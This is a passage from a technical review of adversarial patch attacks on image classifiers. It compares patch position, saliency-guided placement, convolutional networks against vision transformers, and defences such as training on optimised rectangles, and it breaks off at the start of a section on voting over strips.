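Most of these blocks are strong partly because their colour changes are unlimited. *Sparse-PGD* also tested blocks under an L-infinity budget, on a standard ResNet-34 that classified 83.0% of ImageNet-100 images correctly. The blocks were a disc of 208 pixels (0.4% of the image) and a letter "A" of 1,747 pixels (3.5%). The attack chose their position and content.

| Largest change per value | Still correct with the disc | Still correct with the letter |
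|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 44.2% | 2.0% |
| 16/255 | 24.0% | 0.8% |
| 32/255 | 15.6% | 0.8% |
| 64/255 | 8.8% | 0.6% |

At 8/255 the disc fooled the network on nearly half of the images it had classified correctly. The disc's L2 size was at most 0.78, about one sixteenth that of whole-image noise with the same ε. Under the linear model, the disc would be only about 1.3 times as strong as typical noise if the gradient's energy were spread evenly. Inception v3 lost only about 6% of its correct answers to unstructured noise at twice this ε. The networks and class sets differ, but that is unlikely to explain so wide a gap, which again suggests that the attack found unusually sensitive places.

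The letter succeeded almost everywhere at 8/255, so a large colour change isn't necessary once the optimised region covers a few per cent of the image. Strength matters a lot for smaller regions such as the disc, where raising the limit from 8 to 64 steps cut the share of images that survived by a factor of five.

### Access and newer networks

Optimised blocks do less damage when the attack has no access to the gradient, but they still do some. *Sparse-PGD* tested the gradient-free attack Sparse-RS alone against the standard ImageNet-100 network, using 10,000 steps and two 10 by 10 blocks of any valid colour. The attack left 13.0% of the images correctly classified, compared with 4.0% for the full combination of attacks.

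White-box attackers can also defeat some of the strongest adversarially trained networks if nothing limits the area or visibility of the change. *A Versatile Framework for Designing Group-Sparse Adversarial Attacks* reports that ATOS always succeeded against robust versions of ConvNeXt-L and Swin-L, which keep 58% and 60% accuracy under AutoAttack. The changes were plainly visible and often added recognisable features of the new class to the picture. This is a much weaker result than fooling a standard network with a 2% block, because a person might also see some of the new class in the altered image.

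## Where on the image does a block do most damage?

A block with fixed content usually does most damage on or near the main object. But the most damaging position varies from image to image, and attackers have also succeeded by changing only the background or the outermost pixels. Position matters most when the block's content is weak or the network is hard to fool. Against an undefended ImageNet network, a strongly optimised block covering 5% of the image works almost anywhere.

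In the linear model, an optimised block does most damage where it covers the most gradient energy, assuming the attacker redesigns its content for every position. A block with fixed content can cover a sensitive region and do no damage, because its colours happen to push the score the wrong way there. A block that replaces pixels also removes whatever was underneath, which does more damage on the object than on empty sky.

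### One ready-made patch at thousands of positions

Kimhi, Mendelson and Kimhi (2025) built the PatchMap dataset to test position separately from content, and describe it in *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Selection and Location*. They took ten existing patches, each optimised in advance to produce one particular class and known to work on several convolutional networks. They slid each patch over 224 by 224 ImageNet pictures in steps of two pixels, at its original size of 50 by 50 pixels and shrunk to 25 by 25 and 10 by 10. The patch replaced the pixels beneath it, with no limit on how much they changed, and its content was not adapted to the picture.

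The target was a standard ResNet-50, and any wrong answer counted as a success. The table gives the share of originally correctly classified pictures that the network got wrong with the block in at least one position. It also gives the largest drop in the correct class's probability across positions for each picture, averaged over pictures.

| Patch size | Share of the area | "Plate": fooled at some position | "Plate": largest fall | "Guitar": fooled at some position | "Guitar": largest fall |
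|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 × 50 | 4.98% | 84% | 62 points | 94% | 71 points |
| 25 × 25 | 1.25% | 79% | 60 points | 82% | 62 points |
| 10 × 10 | 0.20% | 69% | 45 points | 71% | 48 points |

At a single random position, the 50-pixel Plate patch fooled the same network on only 39% of pictures, so on average it works at 39% of the positions on a picture. If both tests used similar pictures, the patch worked at nearly half of the positions on pictures where it could fool the network at all. The 25-pixel version succeeded on 19% of pictures at random positions. By the same reasoning, it worked at about a quarter of the positions on pictures where it could succeed.

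The best patch depends on whether the attacker controls the position. Guitar could fool more pictures than Plate in at least one position, but at random positions it fooled 32%, a lower rate than Plate's. Kimhi and colleagues also counted the pictures that each patch fooled at more than a given share of positions. Guitar fooled more pictures for shares up to about 40%, and Plate fooled more above that.

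### How far to trust the worst-position figures

The 84% figure comes from a very generous test, which counts a picture as a failure if the patch causes an error at even one position. The grid has 12,544 positions, 7,744 of which leave room for a 50-pixel square. If a patch had a 0.1% chance of success at each of 1,000 independent positions, it would succeed somewhere on 63% of pictures. Results at neighbouring positions are related, so testing many positions inflates the figure by less than this example suggests, but still inflates it. Pictures that the network only just classifies correctly are the most likely to fail somewhere.

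Borderline pictures are probably not the whole explanation. Even the 10-pixel Plate patch, at its worst position, lowered the probability of the correct class by 45 percentage points on average, which is a large drop for pictures that were already close to being misclassified.

A more basic problem is that it is unclear how many pictures were tested. Kimhi and colleagues describe a sweep over all 50,000 validation pictures with ten patches at three sizes, which would take about 19 billion predictions. They report only about 110 million "passes", and attribute the difference to processing pictures in batches and skipping positions where the patch would not fit. Skipping those positions removes only about a fifth of the total. Batching would explain nearly all of the remaining difference if each pass were a batch of 128 pictures, but the paper also describes the released data as roughly 100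 million predictions. That many would cover about 3,700 combinations of picture and patch in full, or some 370 pictures with all ten patches. A random sample of that size would be enough for rough figures, but the paper does not explain how such a sample was chosen.

The experiment also had no blank-square control to show how much of the 84% comes from covering the object. The control matters even more for the smallest patch, because shrinking a patch from 50 to 10 pixels wide merges about 25 pixels into one, which may destroy much of the fine detail that made it adversarial.

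### Placing the block on the object

Trying thousands of positions takes thousands of queries, so Kimhi and colleagues instead chose the position using a segmentation network, DeepLab-v3+, which labels every pixel as background or as part of some kind of object. They placed the patch where it covered the most object, according to that network's confidence. Choosing the position this way requires no access to the classifier under attack.

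They compared this rule with a random position and with a "fixed" position, the best of four preset offsets from the centre. The table gives the share of correctly classified pictures on which the 50-pixel Plate patch fooled the classifier.

| Network | Random | Fixed | On the object |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 39% | 32% | 46% |
| ResNet-50, adversarially trained | 36% | 31% | 39% |
| ResNet-18 | 57% | 46% | 63% |
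| MobileNet-V2 | 48% | 41% | 55% |
| EfficientNet-B1 | 37% | 35% | 43% |

Placing the patch on the object did more damage than random placement in every row of Kimhi and colleagues' table. They report an average gain of 8 points for the four standard networks, but their figures average 6.5, and no row reaches 8. Across all the networks, patches and sizes they compared, the gain ranged from 2 to 7 points and averaged about 4. The 13-point gain they report over fixed positions does match their figures, but those positions were a weak baseline, since random placement nearly always beat them.

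They also say that a 10-pixel patch covering "barely 2%" of the picture fooled ResNet-18 on 27% of pictures when placed on the object and 18% when placed at random. But a 10-pixel square covers 0.2%, and they list only 5, 15, 25 and 50 pixels as the sizes for that experiment, so it is unclear which size produced the 27%.

The gain from aiming a block at the object could come entirely from covering the object. Kimhi and colleagues justify the rule this way, arguing that a patch should hurt the classifier if it hides the pixels most important for recognising the object.

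### Attacks that leave the object alone

A block can fool a classifier without touching the object. Karmon and colleagues' optimised blocks worked in the corners of photographs. *Sparse-RS* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) altered only a frame two pixels wide around the edge of the picture, using any valid colours. On a 224 by 224 image, the frame contains 1,776 pixels, or 3.5% of the area.

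A white-box attack on the frame fooled both VGG and ResNet-50 on every picture. A black-box search with at most 10,000 queries succeeded on 90.2% of pictures for VGG and 94.0% for ResNet-50. The frame hides almost nothing that identifies the object, so covering the object cannot explain these errors.

An attack concentrated on the background can also work against an adversarially trained network. In *Towards Robustness against Unsuspicious Adversarial Examples*, Tong, Guo and colleagues (2020) divided each picture into foreground and background, for some datasets using a model that predicts where people look. Their attack makes small changes to the foreground and much larger ones to the background, where they argue people will find them less suspicious. An extra term in the objective keeps the altered background from attracting attention.

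One test set an L2 limit of 2 for the foreground and 20 for the background. A perturbation with an L2 size of 20, spread evenly over a background that fills 45% of a 224 by 224 image, changes each pixel value by about 20 brightness steps. A network trained to resist ordinary attacks with an L2 size of 2 was less than 10% accurate under this attack.

This result is weak evidence about which region is more vulnerable. The background's perturbation limit was ten times the foreground's and ten times the limit the network had trained against, so a collapse in accuracy is unsurprising. A fair comparison would swap the two limits, or attack one region at a time with perturbations of the same L2 size. The perturbation also covered the whole region rather than a block, and the test set had only 100 images. The experiment does show that leaving the object nearly untouched doesn't protect the classifier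 when the background can change a lot.

### Searching for position and content together

An attacker who can redesign a block's content gains less from choosing its position, at least against an undefended network. Rao, Stutz and Schiele (2020), in *Adversarial Training against Location-Optimized Adversarial Patches*, measured this on CIFAR-10 and German traffic signs, both at 32 by 32 pixels. Their blocks were 8 by 8 pixels (6.25% of the image), could take any valid colours, and had to stay off the central 10 by 10 pixels.

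The attack is white-box and untargeted. At each step it changes the block's values in the direction of the gradient's sign. It then tries moving the block two pixels up, down, left and right, and keeps whichever move raises the loss most, if any does. The table compares this search with blocks that stay where they start, either near the top left corner or at random positions. It shows the share of test pictures the network misclassified, including those it misclassified without an attack. Every attack had 33 attempts per picture, and one success was enough.

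| Network | Near the top left corner | Random positions | Positions improved by search |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, standard | 99.9% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| CIFAR-10, trained against blocks at random positions | 51.0% | 60.9% | 63.3% |
| Traffic signs, standard | 12.5% | 95.4% | 98.8% |
| Traffic signs, trained against blocks at random positions | 3.4% | 11.3% | 16.4% |

On the standard CIFAR-10 network, position made no difference because almost every attack succeeded. On traffic signs it made a large difference, even though the attacker optimised the block's content in both cases. The sign is usually in the middle of the picture, so the network may have learned to ignore the corners. A network can also be deliberately trained to ignore a chosen area. A traffic-sign network trained against blocks in one fixed position misclassified 3.0% of pictures when the block stayed there, but 85.6%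 when the block could be placed elsewhere.

Most of the benefit came from trying several positions. The "random" column already shows the worst result from 33 starting positions, and moving the block during the attack added only between 0 and about 5 points. Moving the block helped more when the attacker had less time. With 50 steps and three attempts, it raised the error of the CIFAR-10 network trained against random blocks from 16.8% to 25.7%. This comparison favours moving the block, because testing all four directions takes five times as many passes through the network per step.

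Rao and colleagues also mapped where blocks ended up after 1,000 attempts. Nearly every allowed position could cause an error on the standard network, but only particular positions did on networks trained against blocks. On those networks, many of the places where the search settled caused no error.

A black-box attacker can also search for position and content together. The patch version of Croce and colleagues' attack, which adapts the Square Attack, starts with a block of random coloured squares at a random position. It then repeatedly tries four changes to the content followed by a new position. The shift can be up to 168 pixels in each direction at first, and this limit shrinks steadily to zero. For targeted attacks, only one query in ten tests a new position, because the block is larger and so has more content to optimise and fewer possible positions.

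| Attack | VGG | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Untargeted, 20 × 20 block, at most 10,000 queries | 87.8% | 79.5% |
| Same block, white-box | 98.3% | 82.2% |
| Targeted, 40 × 40 block, at most 50,000 queries | 72.7% | 55.6% |
| Same block, white-box | 99.4% | 94.8% |

These blocks could also take any valid colours, and the white-box rows come from an adapted version of Rao and colleagues' method. In the untargeted attack, half of all pictures needed fewer than about 440 queries. Croce and colleagues varied how often the attack moved the block, from one query in ten to nine in ten. Moving it in one query out of five gave the highest success rate or close to it, so most queries were better used to change the block's content. The test doesn't show how much searching for a position helps, because the block moved in every version.

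Another of their experiments suggests that the gain from searching over positions can be close to zero for a larger block. With white-box access, they trained universal 50 by 50 blocks at random positions, each to produce a chosen class. At random positions on new pictures, the blocks succeeded 99.6% of the time against VGG and 94.9% against ResNet-50. PatchMap's ready-made patches were the same size and needed only to cause some error, yet the Plate patch succeeded just 39% of the time at random positions. A search over positions can partly make up for content that does not suit the network, but it adds little when the content does suit it.

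The black-box results also cast some doubt on PatchMap's result for its smallest patch. Croce and colleagues tested an older attack, TPA, which chooses a position and a texture from a ready-made dictionary. With 20 by 20 blocks and up to 10,000 queries, it fooled ResNet-50 on 49.0% of pictures. PatchMap reports 69% for a patch with a quarter of that area and unchanging content, after trying at most 11,664 positions. An exhaustive search may be better than TPA's, and the pictures and network weights may have differed, but the 69% should be treated as provisional until someone repeats the experiment.

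### Do saliency maps predict the worst position?

A saliency map estimates how much each part of an image matters to a classifier. If such maps reliably marked the position where a block does most damage, an attacker would not need to search for it. Segmentation maps, which mark objects without using the classifier, are an easy substitute, and PatchMap allows a rough test of them.

Kimhi and colleagues report that the segmentation network's confidence that an area contains an object correlates strongly with the damage a patch does there, when that confidence exceeds 0.2. In their example maps, most of the worst positions lay on the object, but much of the object was not especially vulnerable. The confidence map can therefore narrow the search for the worst positions but cannot identify them on its own.

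The success rates show the same pattern. For the 50-pixel Plate patch on ResNet-50, random placement succeeded on 39% of pictures, placement on the object on 46%, and the best position on 84%. The segmentation rule therefore achieved about a sixth of the possible gain over random placement. For the 25-pixel version, the rates were 19%, 21% and 79%, so it achieved about a thirtieth. These fractions are approximate, because the worst-position test may have used fewer pictures. The segmentation network was also poorly suited to the task, because its training data covered only 20 kinds of object, while ImageNet has 1,000 categories.

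A map computed from the classifier itself ought to do better. Dutta and Zhang (2025), in *IAP*, use Grad-CAM, a method that combines the outputs of a network's last convolutional layer, weighting each one by how strongly it affects the score of the correct class. Their attack also takes visibility into account. It gives each possible position the score

Σ J(p) / V(p),

where the sum runs over the pixels p in the block, J is the Grad-CAM value and V estimates how easily a person would notice a change there. V is low in busy textures and high in smooth areas and along horizontal or vertical edges. The attack chooses the position with the highest score, so it may pass over the most vulnerable spot in favour of a less vulnerable one with more texture.

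With blocks of 84 by 84 pixels, or 14% of the picture, the attack made four ImageNet networks classify at least 99.1% of pictures as "toaster". It penalises visible changes but sets no fixed limit on them. In the same tests, the methods of Brown and colleagues and of Karmon and colleagues, which do not use this score, succeeded on 93.6% to 100% of pictures. Rates this high cannot show how much the choice of position contributed. Smaller blocks leave more room for differences in success rate. With a block covering 2% of the picture, the attack's rate fell to 72.2% on one of the networks, Swin Transformer Base.

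The blocks were very hard to see. When Dutta and Zhang showed 28 people pairs of clean and altered pictures, the participants identified the altered one 4.2% of the time, compared with 94.5% for a block made by PGD with a limit of 16/255. The block's position explains only part of this. Dutta and Zhang attribute most of it to the attack's update method, which changes a pixel's brightness but keeps its base colour.

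Saliency maps are also unreliable for finding a block after the attack. Across the four networks, the peak of the Grad-CAM map lay outside the block on about 70% of the altered pictures. A random point would fall outside a block of this size about 86% of the time, so the peak gives some information about the block's location. But a defender who relied on it would usually look in the wrong place, as with the gradient maps that Karmon and colleagues tested.

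### Do worst positions carry over to other networks?

An attacker without access to a network might find the most damaging position for a block on a different network and reuse it. Kimhi and colleagues define a test that applies positions found on one network to another and measures the success rate, but they report no results from it.

Indirect evidence suggests that, across networks, a block generally does more damage when it is on the object. The segmentation rule used no information about the classifiers, yet it beat random placement for every network, patch and size in the comparison. However, it captured only a small part of the possible gain on ResNet-50, so this result does not show that two networks share the same worst position. A vision transformer might differ further, because it divides the image into a grid of squares and a block can line up with that grid or straddle it.

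Dutta and Zhang reused positions across models in a black-box version of their attack. They used ResNet-50 to choose each position, from its Grad-CAM map, and to prepare the block, then refined the block with up to 12,000 queries to the target model. This fooled five other convolutional networks on 89% to 97% of pictures. The attack was untargeted and the block again covered 14% of the picture, so many other positions might have worked equally well.

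Even if a good position carries over to another model, the block's content may not. When Croce and colleagues moved their universal 50 by 50 blocks from VGG to ResNet-50, the success rate fell from 99.6% to 0.0%, and in the other direction from 94.9% to 3.3%. These were targeted attacks, so the blocks may still have caused other errors.

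## Do convolutional networks and vision transformers fail on blocks in the same way?

No, they fail differently. Vision transformers cope better than convolutional networks when many blocks are missing or damaged at random, but a single strong block optimised to fit the transformer's grid usually fools transformers more often. Convolutional networks can be easier to fool when the block is faint or when the attacker changes only some of its pixels. Training also matters, sometimes as much as the architecture.

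### From a block to the output of a convolutional network

Each output of a convolutional network's first layer depends on a small window of pixels, called its receptive field. Later layers combine neighbouring outputs from earlier ones, so their receptive fields are progressively larger. For a 224 by 224 image, the last convolutional layer of ResNet-50 produces a 7 by 7 grid of outputs spaced 32 pixels apart. Their receptive fields are wider than the image, so a block can affect all 49 positions, though it usually affects the nearest ones most.

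*DetectorGuard* (2021) gives a formula for how far a block can reach. Along each axis, a block p pixels wide affects at most

⌈(p + r − 1)/s⌉

positions, where r is the width of the receptive field, s is the spacing and the brackets mean rounding up. Suppose a network had the same 32-pixel spacing but receptive fields only 32 pixels wide. A 32 by 32 block, which covers 2% of the image, could then affect two positions in each direction, or 4 of the 49.

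The network next averages each feature over the 49 positions, a step called average pooling, and computes the class scores from the averages. This last computation is linear, so each position can be given its own margin, the amount by which it favours the correct class over a rival. The network's margin is the average of the 49. If every position starts with a margin of m and the block changes four of them to c, the answer changes when

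45m + 4c < 0.

The margin at each corrupted position must therefore fall below −11.25m, so that the position favours the rival more than 11 times as strongly as an ordinary position favours the correct class. If only one position is corrupted, the factor is 48. If the block reaches all 49 positions, as it can in ResNet-50, the margin at each only needs to be just below zero.

*PatchGuard* (2020) identifies large receptive fields and average pooling as two major sources of weakness. Pooling gives each position a fixed weight of 1/49 but doesn't limit its value, so a few extreme values can outweigh many ordinary ones.

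### From a block to the output of a vision transformer

A vision transformer cuts the image into fixed squares, commonly 196 squares of 16 by 16 pixels, and converts each into a list of numbers called a token. It adds one more token, the class token, which contains no pixels and from which the last layer computes the answer. In every layer, a step called attention replaces each token with a weighted sum of information from all 197. Gu, Tresp and Qin (2021), in *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Patch Perturbations?*, write the weight that token i gives to token j as

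α_ij = exp(Z_ij) / Σ_k exp(Z_ik).

Z_ij is a match score, which the network computes by multiplying a "query" vector from token i by a "key" vector from token j. One block can therefore influence every other token as early as the first layer.

Unlike the weights in average pooling, these weights depend on the image's contents. If all match scores are equal, each token gets about 0.5% of the total weight. A token gets half of the total if its score is 5.3 higher than the others, and 99% if its score is 9.9 higher. An attacker who controls a token can increase its influence by making its contents extreme, as in a convolutional network, or by raising its weight.

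*Give Me Your Attention* (Lovisotto, Finnie and colleagues, 2022) explains how one token can get a high attention weight from nearly all the others at once. When the queries form one cluster and the keys form another some distance away, moving a single key towards the queries raises its match score with all of them. In simulations, the attacker needed a smaller change when the matrices that produce queries and keys had larger weights. Training makes these weights large. In the first layer of DeiT-B, a vision transformer, the combined matrix could stretch a vector by a factor of up to 175 after training, compared with 0.8 before.

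Ordinary gradient attacks make little use of this weakness because the gradient through the attention weights is typically about a twentieth of the gradient through the tokens' contents. Lovisotto and colleagues therefore added a term to the attacker's objective that directly raises the match score between the class token and the attacked token. They tested 1,000 ImageNet pictures with a 16 by 16 block, which covered 0.5% of the area. The block exactly filled one of the transformer's squares and could take any valid colours. The table shows the remaining accuracy after 250 steps of PGD with momentum, which smooths the gradient over successive steps.

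| Network | No attack | Corner block | Corner block, attention term | Central block | Central block, attention term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 80.6% | 49.0% | – | 31.1% | – |
| ViT-B | 85.0% | 3.1% | 0.1% | 2.4% | 0.2% |
| DeiT-B | 82.0% | 16.8% | 13.1% | 20.9% | 11.7% |

Both transformers did worse than ResNet-50 even without the attention term, so the gap does not depend on an attack that only transformers face.

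DETR, an object detector that combines a convolutional network with a transformer, provides better evidence that redirecting attention can cause failures by itself. Lovisotto and colleagues placed a 64 by 64 pixel block near the top left corner, covering less than 0.64% of the picture, and optimised it only to raise match scores in the transformer's first layer, without using the detector's output. This cut one version's standard accuracy score from 54.4 to 2.1. Three other versions kept scores of 10 to 30, and the test used only 100 pictures.

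### Missing blocks and optimised blocks

Vision transformers can still classify a picture when much of it is missing. In *Intriguing Properties of Vision Transformers*, Naseer, Ranasinghe and colleagues (2021) blacked out randomly chosen 16 by 16 pixel squares of ImageNet pictures. With half of the squares gone, the transformer DeiT-S classified 70% of pictures correctly, while the convolutional network ResNet-50 managed 0.1%, no better than guessing among 1,000 classes. The larger DeiT-B was still 37% accurate with 90% of the picture missing.

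The two architectures are usually trained differently, which could explain part of this gap. Gu and colleagues removed that difference by training ResNet-50 and DeiT-small (DeiT-S) with the same recipe, which gave them similar accuracy on unaltered pictures (78.8% and 79.9%). They then damaged random squares with 15 kinds of natural corruption, such as blur, at the highest severity. In a separate test, they used the LaVAN method to optimise one or more squares over 10,000 steps, allowing any valid colours. The table shows the share of pictures that each network originally classified correctly but then got wrong.

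| Squares changed, out of 196 | ResNet-50 | DeiT-small |
|---|---|---|
| 32, natural corruption | 3.7% | 1.8% |
| 96, natural corruption | 18.2% | 7.4% |
| 196, natural corruption | 49.8% | 38.9% |
| 1, optimised | 30.6% | 61.5% |
| 2, optimised | 59.3% | 95.4% |
| 4, optimised | 87.2% | 100% |

One optimised square fooled DeiT-small more often than natural corruption of the entire image did. The transformer kept its advantage on randomly corrupted squares when both kinds of network were trained with the same recipe, but the advantage was much smaller than in the blackout test. Corrupted squares still contain some information, so the two tests are not directly comparable. Training can also narrow the gap. *Hardwiring ViT Patch Selectivity into CNNs using Patch Mixing* (2023) inserted squares from other images into the training images of convolutional networks, which then did better on several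 tests with partly hidden objects.

Attention may explain both halves of the table. Attention weights always add up to 1, so when damaged squares match poorly with the other tokens, the remaining squares receive more weight. Naseer and colleagues observed this in DeiT-B, whose later layers concentrated on the still-visible parts of the picture. But because the weights depend on what the squares contain, an attacker can design a square that matches well with every token. Random damage is very unlikely to produce such a square, much as random noise rarely points in a direction that causes errors.

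Gu and colleagues tested this explanation by attacking other architectures. Mixer divides the picture into the same kind of squares but has no attention. A single optimised square fooled Mixer on 31.4% of pictures, about as often as it fooled ResNet-50. Swin Transformers, which compute attention only within local windows, were about as robust as convolutional networks. Making DeiT's attention weights more even also made it less vulnerable. Attention across the whole picture is therefore probably responsible for much of the weakness, since the squares alone are not enough to explain it.

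It is less certain how far attention moves to the block. Gu and colleagues computed gradient maps for attacked pictures and found that the largest value lay inside the block 8.3% of the time for DeiT-small and 0.17% of the time for ResNet-50. A random square would contain it about 0.5% of the time. The gradient is clearly more concentrated on the block in DeiT, but on most pictures the peak is elsewhere. These maps may understate the change in attention, since so little of the gradient passes through the attention weights.

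### Blocks that do not fit the grid

An attacker does the most damage to a transformer by filling whole tokens, the square patches into which the model divides an image. When Gu and colleagues optimised a 16 by 16 pixel block at random positions instead of aligning it with a token, the share of pictures that fooled DeiT-small fell from 61.5% to 47.9%. A block misaligned in both directions overlaps four tokens and controls only part of each. DeiT-small was still more vulnerable than ResNet-50.

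Moving a finished block without optimising it again weakens the attack much more. After a shift of one pixel, blocks made for DeiT-small fooled the model less than 0.3% of the time. After a shift of 16 pixels, which lined them up with the next square, they fooled it 8.4% of the time, compared with 0.3% for ResNet-50. Gu and colleagues call aligned blocks "highly effective", which overstates this result but fits larger blocks better. A block 112 pixels wide fooled DeiT-small 34.5% of the time after moving 16 pixels sideways, but only 5.3% after moving 4 pixels.

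Blocks smaller than a token are also much weaker. When Lovisotto and colleagues reduced the width of their corner block from 16 pixels to 8, DeiT-B's accuracy rose from 13.1% to 65.3%. *Adversarial Token Attacks on Vision Transformers* (Joshi, Jagatap and Hegde, 2021) compared architectures by perturbing five blocks of various sizes. Transformers did at least as well as ResNets when the blocks were smaller than a token, but worse as the blocks approached the size of a full token.

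The architectures also differ in how much the block's position matters. Gu and colleagues found that blocks fooled ResNets most often near the centre of the picture, even when the main objects were in the corners. They suggest that central pixels affect more of the network's later outputs. DeiT was about equally vulnerable everywhere, even when the object was in the centre. Lovisotto and colleagues similarly found that moving the block from the corner to the centre lowered ResNet-50's accuracy by about 18 points but changed the transformers' accuracy much less.

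### Why studies rank the architectures differently

Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2022) found in *Patch-Fool* that the ranking depends on how strongly the attacker changes a block and how many of its pixels change. Their attack selects the square block that receives the most attention in a transformer's fifth layer, or the one with the largest average gradient in a ResNet. The table shows accuracy under attack on 2,500 ImageNet images. Attacks in the first three rows were limited in how much they could change each value, while those in the last three were limited only in the number of pixels they could change.

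| Perturbation | DeiT-S | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| One whole block, at most 8/255 | 66.8% | 51.2% |
| One whole block, at most 32/255 | 45.8% | 35.2% |
| One whole block, at most 128/255 | 14.5% | 24.6% |
| About a tenth of one block | 69.0% | 57.0% |
| Nearly all of one block (0.5% of the image) | 7.9% | 24.0% |
| The same number of pixels, anywhere in the image | 3.6% | 0.2% |

ResNet-50 was more vulnerable than DeiT-S when the changes were faint or affected few pixels, but less vulnerable when a whole block changed strongly. The last two rows show the effect of arrangement separately from the number of pixels. Letting the pixels spread over the whole picture instead of confining them to a block strengthened the attack against both networks, but far more against ResNet-50, which became the weaker of the two.

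The number of blocks also affects the comparison. With a single block of unlimited strength, DeiT-B and ResNet-152 had almost equal accuracy, at 22.1% and 22.6%. Adding a term to increase attention to the block lowered DeiT-B to 19.0%. With two blocks, DeiT-B was clearly weaker even without that term, at 1.3% compared with 7.4% for ResNet-152.

Gu and colleagues disagree with Fu and colleagues about faint blocks. Gu and colleagues found that, at 8/255, a single block fooled DeiT-small slightly more often than ResNet-50 (4.1% and 2.9% of the time), and that the gap was much larger for a 32 by 32 block (38.7% and 20.9%). The training recipe may explain the disagreement, because Fu and colleagues used the official ResNet weights instead of retraining the network with DeiT's recipe. Fu and colleagues also chose the most sensitive squares, while Gu and colleagues tested positions throughout the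 picture.

The recipe can have an effect this large. Gu and colleagues trained versions of ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 that differed in how they rescaled weights and internal values. A single optimised block fooled a version with weight standardisation on 51.3% of images. Adding group normalisation raised this to 71.1%, although accuracy on unaltered images hardly changed.

A weak attack can also reverse the ranking. Using a central block without momentum, Lovisotto and colleagues measured 44.2% accuracy for DeiT-B and 41.5% for ResNet-50, so the transformer looked slightly more robust. Adding momentum reduced accuracy to 20.9% and 31.1% respectively, making the transformer less robust. Naseer and colleagues also found transformers more robust than convolutional networks, but they used a universal block, which probably exploits the match scores within each picture less effectively than a block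 made for that picture alone.

Joshi and colleagues' results show why one network should not be chosen to represent each architecture. They used public weights and let the attacker change the pixels in one 16 by 16 block by any amount. ResNet-101 kept 49.5% accuracy, far more than ViT's 13.6% or DeiT's 17.3%, but ResNet-50 kept only 19.9%. The difference between ResNet-50 and DeiT is about eight of their 300 pictures. When they let the attacker change five blocks but limited each change to one brightness step, Wide ResNet kept 11.6%, less than ViT's 15.3%, while ResNet-50 kept 31.2%.

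### Newer transformers

These comparisons date from 2021 and 2022, and most of the networks in them are no longer current. Transformers were still vulnerable to blocks in later tests. *STRAP-ViT* (2026) reports gains for its defence that imply an undefended ViT-B/16 was only about 3.6% accurate on ImageNet under Brown and colleagues' attack. The blocks in that study were 40 to 50 pixels wide, much larger than a single token.

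Pretraining appears to matter for newer models too. *Vision Transformers* (2025) reports a 66.4% attack success rate against a standard ViT-B/16, but 40.0% against a version pretrained on ImageNet-21k, a much larger collection of photographs. The attack fooled DINOv3, a more recent transformer, 65.2% of the time. The standard model was 99.4% accurate without a patch, so the task was much easier than ordinary ImageNet classification, and these rates are not comparable with the earlier ones.

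Image-text classifiers can fail on blocks as well. OpenAI's CLIP, for example, classifies a picture by comparing it with written descriptions. *Revealing Physical-World Semantic Vulnerabilities* (2026) made universal patches for CLIP and tested them on five collections of infrared images. Average success rates were between 95% and 97%, depending on which images the attacker used to make the patch. The rates may be higher or lower on colour photographs, which look quite different from infrared images.

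## Which defences work against blocks, and how does block size limit them?

Training a classifier on optimised blocks makes it harder to fool with blocks, and so does hiding parts of the picture from it. Training on faint whole-image changes helps much less. Some of the hiding methods come with a proof that no block up to a given size can change the classifier's answer. For a block covering 2% of the picture, the best of these methods can prove this for about 65% of ImageNet pictures, and the share falls as the block grows. Accuracy measured against a particular attack is often higher, but a better attack could lower it.

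### Why training on faint changes does not carry over

Ordinary adversarial training changes each pixel value by at most a small ε, so the network never trains on images in which a region's colours have changed completely. Wu, Tong and Vorobeychik (2019), in *Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification*, tested whether this training still helps against such changes. They attacked a network that recognises ten people by changing only the pixels inside eyeglass frames that covered 6.5% of the picture. They also attacked a traffic-sign network by adding stickers to 40 stop signs. The attacks were digital, untargeted and white-box.

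The best adversarially trained face network was less than 40% accurate against strong versions of the attack, and its accuracy on unaltered faces fell below 70%, compared with 98.9% for the original network. Randomised smoothing, which adds random noise to many copies of the picture and returns the most common answer, was less than 20% accurate even against fairly weak attacks. On the stop signs, the best adversarially trained network stayed below 50% against the stronger attacks, while smoothing reached slightly over 60%.

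The face networks did resist the kind of attack they had trained on. Those that Wu and colleagues trained by raising ε in stages kept up to 74% accuracy against a whole-image attack at 8/255, which fooled the original network every time. But frames of this area, filled with any valid colours, fooled the same networks on more than 60% of faces, even though the linear model gives them about the same effect as that whole-image attack. The model is only a rough guide for changes this large, but the comparison suggests that the networks had learned to resist a change only when it is spread thinly across the image.

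Raising ε further does not solve the problem. Training that started at 16/255 made no progress, and traffic-sign networks trained at 32/255 misclassified more than 90% of unaltered signs. A change as strong as a block ruins the image if it is applied to every pixel. Adversarial training also barely lowered the success rate of a randomly placed patch in the PatchMap tests.

### Training on rectangles

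Wu and colleagues trained networks on pictures containing optimised rectangles. For each training picture, they slid a grey rectangle over every position and kept the one that raised the loss most. They then used PGD to optimise the colours inside the rectangle, allowing each value to move by up to half the full range, and trained the network to classify the result correctly. A faster version tested only the 10 or 30 positions where the gradient was largest.

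The traffic-sign network was trained with 7 by 7 pixel squares on 32 by 32 pictures, about 5% of the area. It kept over 90% accuracy on the attacked stop signs, and about 85% with the faster search. There were only 40 signs, so each one changes the accuracy by 2.5 percentage points. The face network trained on rectangles covering about 10% of the picture remained highly accurate against adversarial patches twice that size.

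The attacker had full access to the trained networks, so these tests include an attacker who knows the defence. But the glasses and stop-sign attacks used fixed regions, and an attacker who could choose the most damaging position might do better.

Clean accuracy across all traffic signs fell modestly, from 98.7% to about 95%, though every unaltered stop sign was still classified correctly. Rao and colleagues report no loss of clean accuracy from training on blocks whose position the attack had optimised. In the *Sparse-PGD* tests, training against scattered pixels lowered clean accuracy by about four percentage points on CIFAR-10 but did not lower it on ImageNet-100.

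But this protection is narrow. The ImageNet-100 network trained against scattered pixels still failed on most pictures with two small blocks, and Rao and colleagues' traffic-sign network, trained on blocks in one place, failed when the block moved. None of these results shows whether training on blocks makes a network easier to fool with faint changes to the whole image.

### Voting over strips

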